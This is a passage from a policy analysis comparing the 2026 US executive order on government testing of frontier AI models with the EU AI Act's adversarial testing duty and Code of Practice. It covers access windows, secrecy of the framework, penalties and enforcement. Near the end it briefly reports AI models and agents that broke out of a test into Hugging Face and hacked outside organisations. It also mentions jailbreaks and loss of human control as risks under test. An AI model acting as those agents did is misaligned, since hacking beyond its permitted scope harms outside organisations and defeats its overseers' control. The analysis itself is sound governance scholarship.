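Many press accounts describe the 30 days differently. Breaking Defense (2026) places them "prior to publication", and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* places them before "any wider release". Suppose a company plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. If the 30 days were counted back from publication, they would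 begin on 2 October, a day after the partners received the model.

The final wording sets a maximum of 30 days of access, so even a single day would satisfy it. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find the risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria may cover too few models.

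The 2026 order replaces the 2023 order's rough, public compute threshold with a secret but more relevant one based on hacking ability. A developer could calculate in advance whether its model would pass 10^26 operations, but that figure is a poor indicator of whether the model can hack. A direct test could catch a small model with unusual hacking skills that the compute threshold would miss. For this reason, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the new benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order.

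That comparison is a little unfair to Biden's order, which also told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats from AI, although it did not use those tools to decide which developers had to report. The new test does decide which models are covered, but it measures only hacking ability. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen and was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISSI could still test it under a voluntary agreement.

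The NSA's role has drawn criticism too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the decision lies with the NSA's director rather than a civilian body such as Commerce, and expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. This is slightly overstated, since the order has other agencies help develop the test, but they are all part of the same government. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, which would allow outside scrutiny without publishing the test.

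### Whether the framework is really voluntary

Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Yet within weeks the government had restricted one company's models and influenced the release of another's. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that it forced the models out of public access altogether. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

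On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, because a company that has watched the government restrict a competitor will find it hard to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly calls the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

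Both events show that a developer deciding whether to cooperate has more to consider than the wording of Executive Order 14409. They cannot show how the framework itself operates, because they happened before the administration had finished it and because export controls rest on different legal powers from the order. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to unchecked power, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model while requiring disclosure and access to the courts.

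### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain how the government would measure models or report results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests on 4 August, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

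CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. There has been no sign of its release since.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. The Frontier Model Forum's case for withholding some test questions also applies to a hacking test, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The results need protection too. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

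The order requires a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. The government could publish how to apply, how long a decision takes, how it protects a developer's secrets and how it chooses trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also creates problems for developers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Smaller companies may be at a particular disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. The Center for American Progress suggests that a government could show political favouritism, for example by naming one party's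 national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it without published criteria.

The two orders compare as follows:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Interim thresholds: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A classified test of hacking ability, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered |
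| Risks | Four interim topics: biological weapons, hacking, influencing events through software or tools, and self-replication | Hacking |
| Who tests | The developer, if it chooses to | Government agencies, if the developer gives them access |
| Who sees results | The federal government, with no duty to publish | The federal government, which shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
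| Legal force | Compulsory reporting, but no explicit duty to test and no approval before release; revoked on 20 January 2025 | Voluntary access, with no power to create mandatory licensing |

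## Adversarial testing as a legal duty: the EU AI Act

Unlike either US order, the EU AI Act requires developers to test the most capable models on the EU market. The Act calls these developers "providers" and their models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The duty is in *Article 55* and took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to fine providers that break it.

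### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It is hard for a protocol to be both, because by the time enough people have adopted it to make it standard, researchers have often moved on. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, defines best practice in its glossary as the methods that providers accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond best practice. By those definitions, the industry has not yet agreed on any state-of-the-art test, so such a test can hardly be standardised.

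The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". A provider that ran only ordinary benchmarks, without trying to make the model misbehave, would not meet this requirement. The testing must aim at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

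The EU AI Act does not define adversarial testing. The closest it comes to a definition is in *Annex XI*, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep. These include a detailed description of measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", so red teaming is one example of adversarial testing, and the provider's own staff may do it. The annex requires this description only "where applicable", but it requires evaluation results without that qualification.

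*Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, also leaves the choice of testers open. It calls for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", in particular before a model first goes on the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create legal duties.

On a natural reading, the Act's adversarial testing duty is narrower than the definition of red teaming in the 2023 US order. Running a fixed benchmark would count as model evaluation but not, by itself, as adversarial testing. Having experts try to get a model to help with a weapon would clearly count, because it tests for a systemic risk. A public contest like the one at DEF CON would count only where contestants looked for dangers on that scale, so getting a model to make arithmetic errors would not qualify. A break-in test on the servers that store model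 weights examines the company's security rather than the model, so it fits better under Article 55(1)(d), which requires adequate cybersecurity.

### Which models the duty covers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, releasing a model as open source does not remove the duty.

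Developers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, which they count in tokens (words or parts of words):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order. The same model would pass the EU threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 33 trillion.

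The estimate is lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do. If 50 billion of the 500 billion are active, it falls to 3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The Commission would then have to designate the model, or show that it has high-impact capabilities, before the duty applied.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a specialised model for designing proteins, falls into a "blind spot" even though such models could make biological weapons easier to develop. It attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow guidelines on what counts as general-purpose. The guidelines' criterion is whether a model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and a protein model does neither.

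### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as one example of an evaluation method, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. A signatory could choose other methods from this list, but it must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

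One appendix comes closer to requiring attacks on the model. Evaluations must check whether safeguards hold up "under adversarial pressure", for example when someone tries to jailbreak the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. Another appendix calls for "frequent" red teaming in the older cybersecurity sense, to check network and building security, though a company may substitute other measures that achieve the same thing.

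Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes this list for barely mentioning fundamental rights. The criticism is fair as far as the list goes, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination and threats to privacy. However, a company has more freedom to decide that these other risks don't apply to its model.

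The Code is much more specific than the 2023 White House pledges about what testers need. Testing teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which a member might show by holding a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method or having three years of relevant experience. Teams should get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its reasoning and internal data. They also need enough computing power, staff and engineering support. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. These standards apply to the full assessment before release, whether employees or outsiders carry it out, but not to the lighter checks that companies run during development.

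Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It can also skip them if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

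Under the first exception, the earlier model does not need to have gone through the Code's assessment. A company can use any model that was on the market before the Code came out as the comparison, provided it knows enough about that model and has no reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The exception is mostly useful for smaller and cheaper models, since a new flagship will almost certainly outscore anything from mid-2025.

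"Independent" means that evaluators do not depend on the company financially and reach their conclusions free from its control. The company still chooses them, and the definition does not prohibit it from paying them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer whose outside testers chose their own methods, after which in-house experts rated how harmful the model's answers were. That arrangement probably would not satisfy the Code, because the company's own staff made the decisive judgement.

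After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. In the United States, researchers who test for bias may lack such protection.

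The Code also bars a signatory from going ahead with a release unless it judges the systemic risks acceptable, a condition that the White House pledges left out. The signatory sets the criteria for that judgement and applies them itself.

Most of what a signatory learns goes to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, in a document called a Model Report:

| | AI Office | Public |
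|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | A high-level summary, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce those risks |
| Examples of the model's behaviour | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | None required |
| External evaluators' reports | Any available, subject to confidentiality | Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings |
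| Deadline | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith | None set |

The company may remove commercially sensitive details from the public version. The AI Office gets the full text, except for anything national security law requires the company to withhold.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list. The number of signatures overstates the reach of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to a small number of providers.

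A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not specify what those means are, so Meta could in principle design a testing programme very different from the Code's and argue that it is adequate.

Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the EU AI Act, and the Code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act presumes conformity only for companies that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* incorrectly credits signatories with the same "presumption of conformity". Signatories may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard covers these duties, and there is no sign of one yet.

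The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and it takes their commitments into account when setting fines. In practice, the Code may be becoming the yardstick for all providers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way.

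### Penalties and the first enforcement steps

Providers have had to comply since August 2025, although the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes special rules for models already on the market. Providers of those models have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model.

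The Commission's current text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for supplying misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine or change its amount.

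The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, left this timetable unchanged. It postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to assess compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and can use its new formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

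That approach soon came under pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Benifei's complaint does not show that OpenAI missed a deadline, because a company could publish a blog post before the five days are over.

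On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. No fine or recall is known to have followed.

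Euronews also asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to an unreleased model in a test. The Commission could reply that Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from "the development" of models as well as their use, and the exclusion would not help a company whose model was already on the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this power would be of limited use if the Act did not yet apply to them.

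### How much red teaming the duty guarantees

EU law now requires adversarial testing, though not specifically red teaming, and a company that does no such testing can be fined. Most of the detail about how to test, for how long and with whose help comes from a voluntary code. The standard that might replace the code does not exist yet. The developer also runs most of the tests, chooses the outsiders who run the rest, and decides how much risk is acceptable.

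The vagueness that critics found in the 2023 US order therefore appears in the EU's guidance rather than in its law. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that even the Code gives too little help in turning its requirements into a working risk management system. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting describe the chapter as "a way of complying", which allows for other ways.

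A good argument for this design is that testing methods change faster than legislation. A law that prescribed the 2023 DEF CON format, for example, would be of little use against agents that break into other companies' computers. CSET calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may influence expectations elsewhere.

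Letting developers run the tests is also practical, because they know their models best and giving outsiders deep access to an unreleased model creates a security risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples, run its own tests and fine a company that misleads it, none of which was possible under the White House pledges.

I find this defence persuasive on the wording of the law, but less so on who does the testing. A flexible duty works only if the regulator checks how companies use the flexibility, and the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months. It also receives most of the evidence in confidence, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether it is checking well.

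Researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed a stricter rule under which independent third parties would red-team models with systemic risk, to make the results reliable and comparable. The Code partly does this by requiring external evaluators for most new flagship models, but a signatory that searches for evaluators and finds none can still release its model. A company that never signed the Code can also argue that testing by its own staff was enough.
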